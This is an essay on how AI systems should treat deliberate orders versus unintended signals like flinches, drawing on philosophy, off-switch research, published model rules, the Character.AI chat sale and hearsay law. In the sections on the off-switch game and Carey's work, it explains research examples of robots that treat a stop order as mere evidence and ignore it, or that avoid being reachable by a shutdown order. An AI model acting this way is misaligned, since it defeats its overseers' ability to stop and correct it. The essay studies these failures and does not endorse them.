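In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz explained authority with the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator considers the reasons on each side and decides. If the two people then went on weighing those reasons, and counted the decision as just one more, there would have been no point in going to arbitration. The decision has to replace the reasons the arbitrator considered. Raz called it a pre-emptive reason, and thought that orders from a legitimate authority work the same way. A request is weaker, because the person who receives it may still weigh it against other reasons.

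Suppose an owner tells a robot to stay off the rug. If the order is only evidence, it makes the robot more confident that the rug matters, and the robot weighs the likely damage against the time it would save by crossing. If the order has authority, the robot no longer makes that comparison. The robot may still have to consider reasons the order was not meant to cover, such as a child choking on the other side.

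Raz thought that one person usually has authority over another when the other would do better by obeying than by relying on their own judgment. This fits a simple robot whose owner knows more than it does, but it fits a very capable robot badly, because the owner would lose authority as the robot's judgment improved. Raz also held that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. The owner's authority over the rug seems to rest on something like this, since the rug is hers and she may ruin it if she likes.

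In *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), David Enoch explained requests by distinguishing three ways of giving someone a reason. You can point out a reason they already have, as when you tell a driver that the bridge ahead is closed. You can change the facts so that an existing reason applies, as when a grocer gives customers a reason to buy less milk by raising its price. Or you can make a request, in which case you intend to give the other person a reason, make that intention plain, and intend the reason to depend on their recognising that intention.

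A request works much as speaker meaning does in Grice's analysis, except that recognising the speaker's intention gives the audience part of their reason to do something rather than believe something. An unintended signal therefore can't be a request, because the person has no such intention for anyone to recognise.

An unintended signal can still give someone a reason to act, as the price of milk can. If a guest shivers, you have a reason to shut the window because you already had a reason to keep your guests comfortable. Enoch thought that requests also depend on an existing reason, such as a reason to do a friend small favours if she asks. So the shiver and the request differ less than one might expect. One remaining difference is that the guest can withdraw her request but not her shiver. If she asks you to shut the window and then says "leave it, actually", the reason her request gave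 you is gone.

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall called a reason second-personal if it depends on one person's authority to make a demand and on the other person's being answerable to them. If someone is standing on your foot, your pain is a reason for them to move, and any bystander could point it out. But because it is your foot, you can also demand that they move, which gives them a second-personal reason. An involuntary wince shows others that you are in pain, but it isn't a demand that anyone move.

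### Longing, reluctance and a flinch

Suppose a shopping assistant has a user's card details, and the user has looked at the same expensive coat eleven times this week. The assistant may be right that the user wants the coat, but it does not have permission to buy it. The user may be saving for something else, or may enjoy looking at coats. Even a user who would have said yes can object that the assistant spent the money without asking.

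Philosophers disagree about whether consent requires communication. Heidi Hurd argued in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) that consent is a state of mind, which a person can be in without telling anyone. Tom Dougherty replied in *Yes Means Yes* (2015) that it requires communication. If Hurd is right, a leak could at least be evidence of consent. But the state of mind she described is close to an intention that the other person go ahead, which is different from longing, since people often long for things they have firmly decided against. The browsing history shows longing, but it would take much more evidence to show that intention.

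Evidence of what someone wants sometimes has to substitute for consent. In an emergency, doctors treat unconscious patients guided by whatever they can learn about what the patient would have wanted, because they can't ask. The shopping assistant can ask the user. The user can also give permission in advance by telling the assistant to buy the coat if the price falls below £200. A later fall in price then matters because of that instruction.

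The opposite problem arises when someone feels reluctant but appears to consent. In the Massachusetts case of *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.* (1891), a ship's surgeon was vaccinating passengers. Mary O'Brien told him that she had been vaccinated before. He said he could see no mark and that she should be vaccinated again, and she held up her arm. She later sued over the vaccination, but the court held that her behaviour had indicated consent and that the surgeon could rely on it, whatever her unexpressed feelings.

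The decision protects people who act on what others openly do. It would be hard to run a clinic, or to be a patient, if dread invalidated consent. People go to the dentist reluctantly and are glad to have gone. But a surgeon who noticed that O'Brien was unhappy could have taken a few seconds to ask whether she wanted to go ahead. That would have given her an easy opportunity to refuse, without treating her reluctance as a refusal.

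The same reasoning doesn't apply when someone has refused but looks tempted. A person who agrees unhappily may be under pressure, and a question can relieve it. Asking again after a refusal adds pressure, as the companion apps did when they kept talking after users had said goodbye. A system should therefore be more willing to question a reluctant yes than a no from someone who looks tempted.

Suppose a worker feeding metal into a press flinches. The worker has not ordered the press to stop, and may have flinched at a wasp. Stopping is still sensible, because it wastes a few seconds, while carrying on could crush a hand. The machine needs no permission to stop, so evidence of danger is enough. Railways have long used a similar idea in the dead man's handle, which brakes the train when the driver lets go, even if the driver has fainted. An unconscious driver cannot give an order, but the train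 brakes because the railway decided beforehand what letting go would do.

Stopping isn't always harmless. A car that halts on a motorway because its passenger gasped may cause a crash. The patient with the painful knee wanted the rehabilitation robot to continue through most grimaces. A person who knows the rule can change it. If the worker says "carry on, it was a wasp", the press can resume, and if the patient says beforehand "ignore my face unless I say stop", the robot should generally do so.

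### A robot that treats orders as evidence

Jeon and colleagues' method for learning from behaviour does not account for authority. Designs of this kind treat an order as one more piece of behaviour because they assume, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) states, that human behaviour is the robot's ultimate source of information about human preferences.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that this can still produce a robot that lets people switch it off. The robot can act at once, bypassing its owner, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for the owner to allow it or press the off switch. Its goal is to do whatever is best for the owner, but it doesn't know how good the plan is.

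In the earlier rug example, crossing is worth −2 to the owner if the rug matters and +1 if it doesn't. A perfectly reliable owner always presses the switch when the rug matters and never when it doesn't. A fallible owner, with the same error rates as before, presses it 88% of the time when the rug matters and 27% of the time when it doesn't. The table gives the average value of each option.

| Robot's probability that the rug matters | Cross at once | Switch itself off | Wait for a reliable owner | Wait for a fallible owner |
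|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

With a reliable owner, waiting is always best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, from 0.5 in the first row to 0.02 in the last.

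With a fallible owner, waiting is best in the first row but not in the other two. A robot that is 90% sure the rug doesn't matter expects to do better by crossing before the owner can interfere. In this example, the robot waits only if it puts the probability that the rug matters between about 0.13 and 0.75. Below that range it crosses without waiting, and above it the robot switches itself off without consulting anyone.

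An order does not necessarily stop the robot. Suppose the robot starts with a 0.1 probability that the rug matters and the owner says "stop", with the same error rates as for the switch. The probability rises to 0.27, but crossing is still worth about 0.2 on average, so the robot carries on even though it has understood the order and learned from it. To stop it, the owner has to supply enough evidence that it no longer expects crossing to be worthwhile.

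Leaks can make this worse by making the robot more confident. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 and sees that the owner doesn't flinch as it nears the rug. With the flinch rates used earlier, the probability falls to 0.3, and the robot would still obey "stop". But if three sensors record the owner's calm and the software wrongly treats their readings as independent evidence, the probability falls to 0.07, and the robot would ignore the order.

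Even a robot that knows what its owner wants may have reason to obey, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the owner may know something about the world that the robot does not. The robot may also be wrong about what its owner wants, and a robot with a bad model can be just as confident as one with a good model.

### When the robot's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case in which no order could persuade a faulty robot. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the framework behind the off-switch game. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one, which is worth 2 to half of all owners and −50 to the other half. In one robot in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the software value the worst outcome at +54 instead of −50.

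The faulty robot estimates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever it learns about its owner. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2, the average is negative whatever the owner does. A shutdown order doesn't help, because the robot weighs that order as evidence too and ignores it.

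Carey then considered a robot hard-coded to shut down when told to. The owner orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown. A working robot obeys the first order and gains 1. A faulty one ignores it and starts the risky action, but then shuts down and gains 0. The average is 0.9. The hard-coded rule is a crude version of what Raz described, since the order replaces the robot's assessment instead of contributing to it. The rule protects the owner because it still works when the assessment is wrong.

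The protection fails if the robot can avoid getting the order. In another of Carey's examples, a faulty robot that knows it will have to obey takes a route where nobody can tell it to shut down. Giving robots a large reward for shutting down makes the working ones shut down too, so they do nothing useful. Compensating a robot for exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the order slightly lowers its reward, but not if avoiding it slightly raises the reward, for instance because the robot can reuse the parts of its off switch.

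Later work has specified what a robot must do besides obey. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with a more general shutdown request, and requires that an agent not try to prevent such requests. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent which learns preferences will shut down on request if four conditions hold, including that the person never asks for an unneeded shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. Real users won't reliably meet the first of these, and a system that can see only a chat window won't meet the second.

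These results give designers a practical reason to distinguish deliberate messages from unintended signals. A hard-coded rule needs a definite trigger, such as the word "stop" or a switch. If every frown also stopped the robot, it would hardly ever finish a task, and its owner would soon disable the rule.

### The cost of obeying

Obedience also has drawbacks, because people give bad orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses orders to infer what the person wants. If its model of the person is correct, the second robot does at least as well on average at every step. It does better if the person sometimes makes mistakes, but only by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, though it also takes longer to learn what the person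 wants.

The advantage depends on the robot having the right model. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often. A robot with no concept of a rug's value, for example, would take an order to go round the rug as a mistake. A robot whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more often and still did better than one that followed every order. Milli and colleagues also found a way of estimating preferences that makes the robot follow a person's first order as long as some set of preferences would make that order the best one. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are much better.

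Accepting an authority needn't mean following every order, either. Raz observed that some mistakes are obvious without reviewing the whole question. If you add up thirty numbers and only one has a decimal fraction, you know a whole-number total is wrong without redoing the sum. Similarly, a robot told to put the cat in the washing machine can question the order without reconsidering every decision its owner makes.

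Authority also depends on who is giving the signal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. In their model, this is because toddlers press buttons for no good reason, so a press gives the car very little information. By the same reasoning, the car could ignore a competent adult with a long record of poor decisions. On Darwall's or Raz's view the two cases differ, because the adult has the standing to end her own journey, even for a foolish reason, and the toddler doesn't. Better sensors can't resolve this disagreement, which is the most important practical one between the two approaches.

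### The rules for ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that distinguish between who may instruct a model and what only informs it. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the hierarchy as OpenAI setting the boundaries, developers directing their applications within them, and users directing the model's work subject to both.

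OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this chain of command on grounds of autonomy. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would settle moral questions for everyone who uses them. Text from outside the chain has a lower status. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gave no authority by default to instructions in quoted text, attached files or tool outputs. If an email contains the words "forward this to all your contacts", those words are information about the email, not an instruction to the model.

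The 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec added guidance on memories and other context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should keep what a user said separate from what it has inferred, and should not turn a single request into a standing preference. Preferences it infers from context may never override explicit instructions from the same or a higher level. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that automatically pays a user's bills checks with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed.

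Whether a model can act on what it infers about a user depends on the rule involved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that context alone can override the weakest defaults, which OpenAI calls guidelines, while users have to override stronger ones explicitly. Objectivity is among the stronger defaults. Newsroom America reports that a user can ask for an answer from a particular political perspective, for example, but the model should not supply one merely because it thinks the user would like it. A user's manner may therefore be enough to change the tone of an answer, but not its slant.

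OpenAI also addresses predictions of what people would want if they thought longer. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a user is about to send an angry email and might regret it. The model can mention the possible regret, but it should not treat its prediction, however accurate, as "a decision the user has already made". The same distinction applies between longing for a coat and buying it.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith name three kinds of principal, meaning parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should treat instructions in other sources, such as documents and search results, as information. The constitution relies more on judgment than the Model Spec does, and it gives Claude more room to infer. It defines helpfulness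 as care for people's deeper interests and intentions, and explicitly not as naive instruction-following. Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for smoother prose probably doesn't want new arguments. If someone insists on fixing a bug in a way Claude thinks is inferior, Claude should state its objection and fix the bug their way.

The constitution leaves much less to judgment when it comes to stopping. If people with the proper authority tell Claude to stop an action, it should not undermine them, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". Askell and Carlsmith give a reason much like Carey's, that training is imperfect and a model could have mistaken views or harmful values without knowing it. They say this isn't blind obedience, because Claude may disagree openly. The rule applies whether or not Claude is uncertain, so it covers the case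 in which the robot in the off-switch game would have crossed the rug.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Anthropic says much the same about Claude and its constitution. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. The bank details are an easy case, because asking takes little effort and a mistake would be serious. A harder case is one where a user has given a clear instruction, every other signal suggests they will regret it, and they have already said they don't want to be asked.

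## Is it disrespectful to read what people did not choose to show?

An assistant can follow every instruction and still offend its user by what it infers about them. Suppose the 3 a.m. assistant fixes the letter as asked, then adds that the user seems to be going through a divorce. Even if it is right, many users would feel that it had gone too far, though others might be grateful.

### Choosing how to appear

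James Rachels argued in *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975) that people maintain different relationships partly by showing different sides of themselves. A teacher who is stern in class and silly at home isn't deceiving anyone. The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor bases the right to privacy on people's interest in reasonable control over how they present themselves (*What Is the Right to Privacy?*, abstract in *Marmor on Privacy*, 2014).

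Inference can defeat that interest even when it draws only on facts in plain view. Suppose a woman isn't ready to tell her colleagues that she is pregnant. She turns down wine at a work dinner, moves some early meetings and asks the office's AI assistant to help her postpone a trip. She has hidden none of this, but if the assistant congratulates her in front of her team, she can no longer choose when or how to tell them. Susser's *Information Privacy and Social Self-Authorship* describes privacy as drawing boundaries around what others should know about us, by revealing things as well as by concealing them. The woman might mention that she is driving home, so that nobody wonders about the wine. That would satisfy the other guests, but software that can also see her calendar could still infer that she is pregnant.

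Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the strongest reply in *The Right to Privacy* (1975). She thought that you can violate someone's privacy by how you look or listen, but not just by knowing something about them. A colleague who guesses the truth from a refused glass of wine has done nothing wrong, and probably couldn't help guessing. Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson disagree in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2019), arguing that people can keep a right to privacy over facts they made public without meaning to. Their view would give unintended signals a protection that deliberate messages lack, but it is hard to say what the colleague should have done differently.

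Marmor's account suggests a better answer. He thinks people need a reasonably secure and predictable environment to control how they appear, and that someone violates their privacy by manipulating that environment so that they unjustifiably lose control. The colleague's guess doesn't change the environment, because everyone knows that dinner guests notice who is drinking. But a company that searches all its employees' calendars, emails and purchases for signs of pregnancy does change it, because precautions that used to work no longer do. The objection therefore applies more to building such a system than to drawing any one conclusion.

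### Words that leave their setting

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity puts less weight on control. As *Information Privacy and Social Self-Authorship* summarises it, privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of a setting, not on who has it. A patient who tells a doctor about her drinking expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not her employer. The norms concern whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. The theory protects what people say deliberately as much as what they reveal unintentionally, since people who speak freely in one setting may have good reason to keep quiet in another.

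A 2026 dispute shows why messages need this protection. Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October and put its platform up for sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the proposed sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had confided in "therapist" or "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The data also included IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given users it flagged, so a buyer would get the company's conclusions about people as well as what they wrote.

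In November, 42 attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete data when users asked. In that policy, the company had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Colorado's attorney general said families "never imagined" an auction of these conversations.

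Character.AI replied that it was not selling to a data buyer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) explains that the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered more than $32 million and will keep the service running. The chats will move with the platform so that users can continue their conversations, and the sale excludes accounts of users under 18. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company also argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. A court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

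Such a sale doesn't automatically violate contextual integrity. When a doctor retires and sells her practice, the patients' records usually go to the new doctor, and the patients would be worse off if they didn't. But the new doctor owes them the same confidentiality. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November, promises about users' privacy would have ended when the sale closed. The company's later announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, which is weaker than a duty that users could enforce. The users' words stay in something like their original setting if the new owner takes on the old duties, but keeping the app the same isn't enough.

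The theory is harder to apply where there are no settled norms, as when people confide in a fictional therapist that a start-up owns. Existing norms can also be unfair to people who had little say in them. Nissenbaum allows new practices that serve a setting's purposes better than the old ones, but people then have to argue about those purposes and cannot settle the matter by appealing to norms. It is also unclear how the theory applies when an assistant draws a conclusion and tells nobody, because no information has passed to anyone new.

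### Informants and sources of information

The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished between a good informant and a mere source of information. Fricker's *Group Testimony?* illustrates the difference with a friend who comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose. You can tell from his nose that the afternoon was sunny. If you ask him about the weather, you learn the same thing, but he has also considered your question and answered it for your benefit. Craig thought that in such exchanges people treat each other "as subjects with a common purpose, rather than as objects" that supply true beliefs.

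Fricker also discusses Annette Baier's example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant slept late, his neighbours might be late too, but he would not have betrayed their trust, as he would if one of them asked him the time and he lied. The neighbours who only watch Kant rely on him without trusting him. A company that learns what its users want entirely from their clicks is in the same position, because it gets the information it needs without giving them any part in the inquiry.

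Peter Strawson drew a related contrast in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). We usually engage with other people as participants, so we may resent what they do, thank them, forgive them or argue with them. We can also take what he called the objective attitude and see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. Strawson thought that if your attitude to someone is wholly objective, you can talk and even negotiate with them, but you can't reason with them. An assistant that treats "I'm fine" as a symptom and responds with a soothing script is managing the user.

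However, people often observe each other like this without insult. You can notice your friend's nose and still ask him about the match. Strawson himself said that we sometimes take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, out of curiosity or as a relief from the strains of involvement. He also thought that a psychoanalyst's detachment was different because the analyst aims to make it unnecessary. So learning from someone's appearance or behaviour is wrong only when it replaces conversation, so that nothing the person says makes any difference.

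Strawson added that people can't normally keep up a wholly objective attitude for long. Software can, and it may be unable to take the participant attitude at all if that requires resentment and gratitude. In that case the complaint is against the designers, who decide whether a user's answer can change what the system does.

### Overriding what someone says

Suppose the writing assistant won't return the letter until the user has completed a wellbeing questionnaire. Seana Shiffrin's *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) explains why this is insulting even if the questionnaire is useful. On her account, paternalism means taking over a decision that properly belongs to someone else because you think your judgment is better. The user is entitled to decide what to do with the letter and the rest of the night. The assistant could offer the questionnaire without taking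 over that decision.

Defenders of such interventions can appeal to John Stuart Mill, even though he was generally a strong opponent of paternalism. *On Liberty* (1859) argues that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by can seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. Signals can similarly reveal that someone's words rest on a mistake. If a user asks an AI to delete a file but keeps looking for a paragraph in it, they may have named the wrong file, and pausing before deleting it serves what they want.

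But Mill thought that when the danger was uncertain, others should only warn the man and then let him decide. His argument supports checking with the user, but not overriding a user who has already heard the warning. Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that people who claim to know someone's "real" wishes can ignore or bully the actual person in the name of those wishes. If a system infers preferences from behaviour, its interference could always be defended as serving the user's "real" wishes, and nothing it did would then count as paternalistic.

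### The case for noticing

Florence Nightingale told nurses in *Notes on Nursing* (1859) that the most important practical lesson was what to observe and how. She complained about questions such as whether a patient had a good night. One patient would call a night bad if he slept less than ten hours without waking, while another would not complain after dozing on and off. A nurse who relied only on the answer would know little about how either had slept.

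People also praise teachers who see that a child has stopped eating lunch, and friends who can tell that a cheerful message isn't cheerful. Some people can't safely say what is wrong. A patient whose violent partner is in the room may insist that she fell. Others can't say it at all, such as infants, people having a panic attack and some people with severe disabilities. Carers of people who can't speak sometimes use the Disability Distress Assessment Tool, a form for recording how a particular person looks, sounds and moves when content and when distressed. If they relied only on deliberate messages, they would be ignoring the only evidence these people can give.

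Prégent (2026) argues in *Emotional privacy* that people rely on emotional expressions to coordinate and to know what to expect of one another, even though expressions can mislead. If a colleague is crying at her desk but says she's fine, it would be callous to carry on discussing the budget as if nothing had happened.

But she may not want anyone to mention it. Thomas Nagel observed in *Concealment and Exposure* (1998) that people tactfully leave unacknowledged many things they know about each other. You could suggest doing the budget tomorrow and say nothing about her tears. An assistant could likewise give the 3 a.m. user a shorter, gentler reply without mentioning the pauses. The drawback is that users can't correct a conclusion they don't know the assistant has drawn.

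### What people say they accept

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their own chat histories. They were mostly curious rather than upset. Their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5 across the 215 inferences they rated, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest when an inference was both intrusive and surprising.

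| How participants rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

One participant was startled to read that she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected the software to infer it from her conversations. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate but thought 23 of them were not useful for the system to know. Someone who used ChatGPT mainly for work, for example, saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions.

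Participants' comfort with an inference depended heavily on who received it. Comfort averaged 3.75 when the AI company used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside apps used it to take actions. Contextual integrity would predict this difference even though the information was the same in each case. But there were few participants, they knew a lot about AI, and they saw the inferences in a private session where nobody acted on them.

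A larger survey found that people prefer systems that ask. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked 530 people in 52 countries to rate ways of personalising a chatbot from 0 to 100. Methods that relied on people's explicit judgments averaged 74.2, and methods that inferred things about them averaged 52.5. People were least willing to accept the use of physiological responses and psychological characteristics. Chat history came in between, because they found it useful but felt that it reduced their autonomy. Explicit methods may also be more accurate. In the same study, people's behaviour, such as which of four chatbots they wrote to first, matched their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time.

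Attitudes are more negative when software reads emotions for an employer or a hospital. In *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, Roemmich and Andalibi presented 56 scenarios to a representative sample of 300 American adults and to another 385 from minority groups. Every scenario assumed consent and confidentiality and described a use meant to benefit workers or patients, but participants still judged most of them unfavourably. They were more positive about workplace safety and group-level mental health support than about employers using emotion inferences for medical diagnosis. Roemmich and Andalibi conclude that the theory of contextual integrity should also include the purpose of an information flow. *Feeling unheard* (2025), a summary from the University of Michigan School of Information (UMSI), reports a survey of nearly 600 American adults that found low comfort with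 emotion recognition in all 11 settings, with healthcare the most acceptable.

These surveys suggest that consent and good intentions aren't enough to make people comfortable. They can't settle what is respectful, because people may get used to a practice that wrongs them or object to one that would help them.

### Noticing or surveillance?

If noticing can be kind and surveillance can be insulting, something should distinguish them. Four features seem promising, but each has counterexamples among both the kind and the insulting cases.

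| Feature | Present, but objectionable | Absent, but acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The observer acts for the person's benefit | A father reads his daughter's diary to protect her | A shop assistant helps a customer who looks lost, hoping for a sale |
| The observation is open | An employer announces that cameras will score workers' moods | A teacher quietly notices that a child has no lunch |
| Nobody stores the result | A neighbour peers through a window and soon forgets what he saw | A nurse records a patient's pain |
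| The person can answer back | A jealous husband reads his wife's messages and demands an explanation | A mother feeds a crying baby |

Openness matters mainly because it lets people know what to expect. Parents expect teachers to keep an eye on children, so the teacher doesn't have to announce it. Storage matters because of who may read the record later. The nurse's notes are acceptable as long as they stay with people caring for the patient, whereas Character.AI's users had no such assurance.

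The chance to answer back comes closest to capturing the difference, and even a baby has it to some degree. A baby can't dispute its mother's interpretation, but it can turn away from the bottle, and she will then try something else. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted a similar way to correct the software, which had treated a single request as a habit. The answer also has to be able to change the observer's mind, which it can't do if the jealous husband treats every denial as further proof of an affair. A chance to answer doesn't excuse every way of getting the information, so the husband still should not have read his wife's messages.

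AI systems make these conditions harder to meet. A nurse can watch one ward, but the same software can monitor millions of people, so they can't easily avoid it by going elsewhere, and a mistaken stereotype in it affects all of them. Scale also has benefits, since a user who is struggling at 3 a.m. may have nobody else awake to notice. The permanence of records is easier to change than the scale. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes users who talked to characters for weeks or months while the company stored every exchange. Unlike a friend's memory of a conversation, stored chats don't fade and can be sold, but a company could choose to delete them.

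The deepest difference between being read by a person and being read by an AI may be that the user can't read the AI in return. Prégent argues that people use emotional expressions to communicate with each other, whereas emotion-recognition software treats them as diagnostic data. A patient who sees that a nurse looks worried about him can tell her that he only slept badly. A user can't tell by looking at an assistant what it has noticed.

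Some people find it a relief to talk to a machine instead of a person. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues had people talk about themselves to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed the interviewer was automated were less afraid of disclosing things and showed sadness more intensely than those who believed a person was controlling it. People who open up because they think nobody is watching have the most to lose if a company later lets its staff, advertisers or a new owner read what they said.

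## How does the law treat what people say and what they give away?

Two American rules of evidence, both much older than AI, restrict the use of deliberate communication but largely leave unintended signals alone. One exists because people may lie, and the other because the state may force them to speak. Newer rules on AI and neurotechnology instead restrict the reading of unintended signals.

### Hearsay and the sea captain

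American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the trial that a lawyer offers as proof that it is true, because the other side can't cross-examine a speaker who isn't there. Under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, conduct counts as a statement only if the person intended it as an assertion. According to the drafting committee's notes, printed with the United States Code's *Rule 801* (2010), "nothing is an assertion unless intended to be one". Pointing at a suspect in a line-up is therefore a statement, but putting up an umbrella to keep dry isn't, so a lawyer can use people's umbrellas to prove that it was raining.

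The usual argument for this rule is that a habitual liar is as believable as an honest person when neither is trying to tell anyone anything. Bertelsman (1980) quotes an article's version of this argument, "A man does not lie to himself," in *United States v. Zenni*.

In the *Zenni* case, federal agents searching a house for evidence of illegal bookmaking answered several phone calls from people telling them which bets to place. Prosecutors wanted to use the calls to show that the house took bets. The callers were communicating deliberately, but they meant to place bets, not to tell anyone that the house accepted them, so Judge Bertelsman admitted the evidence. As with Robert noticing Susan's sore throat, a judge applying Rule 801 has to consider, for each conclusion drawn from a statement, whether the speaker meant to convey it.

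English judges in the Exchequer Chamber had taken the opposite view in *Wright v Doe dem. Sandford Tatham* (1837). John Marsden had left property to his steward, Wright, and Marsden's heir argued that Marsden had never been mentally capable of making a will. Wright offered as evidence three letters from people who had since died and who had written to Marsden as they would to any intelligent man. The judges disagreed about whether Marsden had acted on the letters, which might have made them admissible, but they all held that the letters were not admissible merely as evidence of what the writers thought of him.

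Baron Parke, one of the judges, reasoned that a letter saying outright that Marsden was competent would have been hearsay, so a letter that only implied it must be hearsay too. He accepted that the same rule would stop a court from using a captain's conduct as evidence that a ship was seaworthy, even if the captain had inspected it thoroughly and then sailed in it with his family.

The captain's conduct seems much better evidence than the letters. He risked his family's lives on his opinion, whereas people who write letters choose their words to suit the reader. In one of the three letters, a clergyman named Ellershaw thanked Marsden for a church appointment. According to trial testimony, Ellershaw had once mentioned at a party that Marsden couldn't play whist, and the hosts sent for children to play a different card game with him. Ellershaw's letter did not assert that Marsden was competent,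 but it may still have been polite pretence. So the argument about sincerity works best for actions that aren't addressed to anybody. Even then it rules out only lying, so the captain could still have been mistaken about the ship.

The House of Lords still followed the old rule in *R v Kearley* (1992), when it excluded telephone calls from people asking to buy drugs. Parliament replaced the rule for criminal cases in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. A statement now falls under the hearsay rules only if one of the speaker's purposes was to make someone believe it, or to make a person act or a machine operate as if it were true. Someone who types a false age into a website can therefore make a statement covered by these rules even if no one reads it.

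Courts, like philosophers, have trouble with half-intended signals. Rule 801 doesn't define "assertion", which Lloret (2021), in *Assertion and Hearsay*, calls unfortunate because philosophers have studied the concept closely. For doubtful cases, the drafting committee put the burden on whoever claims that the person meant to assert something. An ambiguous sigh would therefore usually be treated as unintended, and the hearsay rule would not exclude it.

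The argument about sincerity applies to an AI assistant only while its users behave as they would if nobody were watching. The captain had no reason to think that a court would study his voyage, but users learn what an assistant responds to and may begin to sigh on purpose to get a response. The other reason for excluding hearsay is that nobody can question the speaker, but an assistant can usually ask the user.

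### Blood, speech and brain responses

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to compel anyone to be a witness against themselves in a criminal case. The leading case on what this covers is the Supreme Court's *Schmerber v. California* (1966). Police arrested a driver in hospital after an accident and had a doctor take his blood, although the driver objected. The Court held by five votes to four that prosecutors could use the test result, because the Fifth Amendment covers only evidence of a "testimonial or communicative nature", and blood is neither. The driver also had a right against unreasonable searches, but the Court found this search reasonable.

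The law against compelled self-incrimination protects what suspects say more than what their bodies reveal, because forcing people to speak makes them take part in convicting themselves, even if everything they say is true. A suspect who has to answer questions must choose between confessing, lying and being punished for silence, while the alcohol in a suspect's blood doesn't depend on any such choice.

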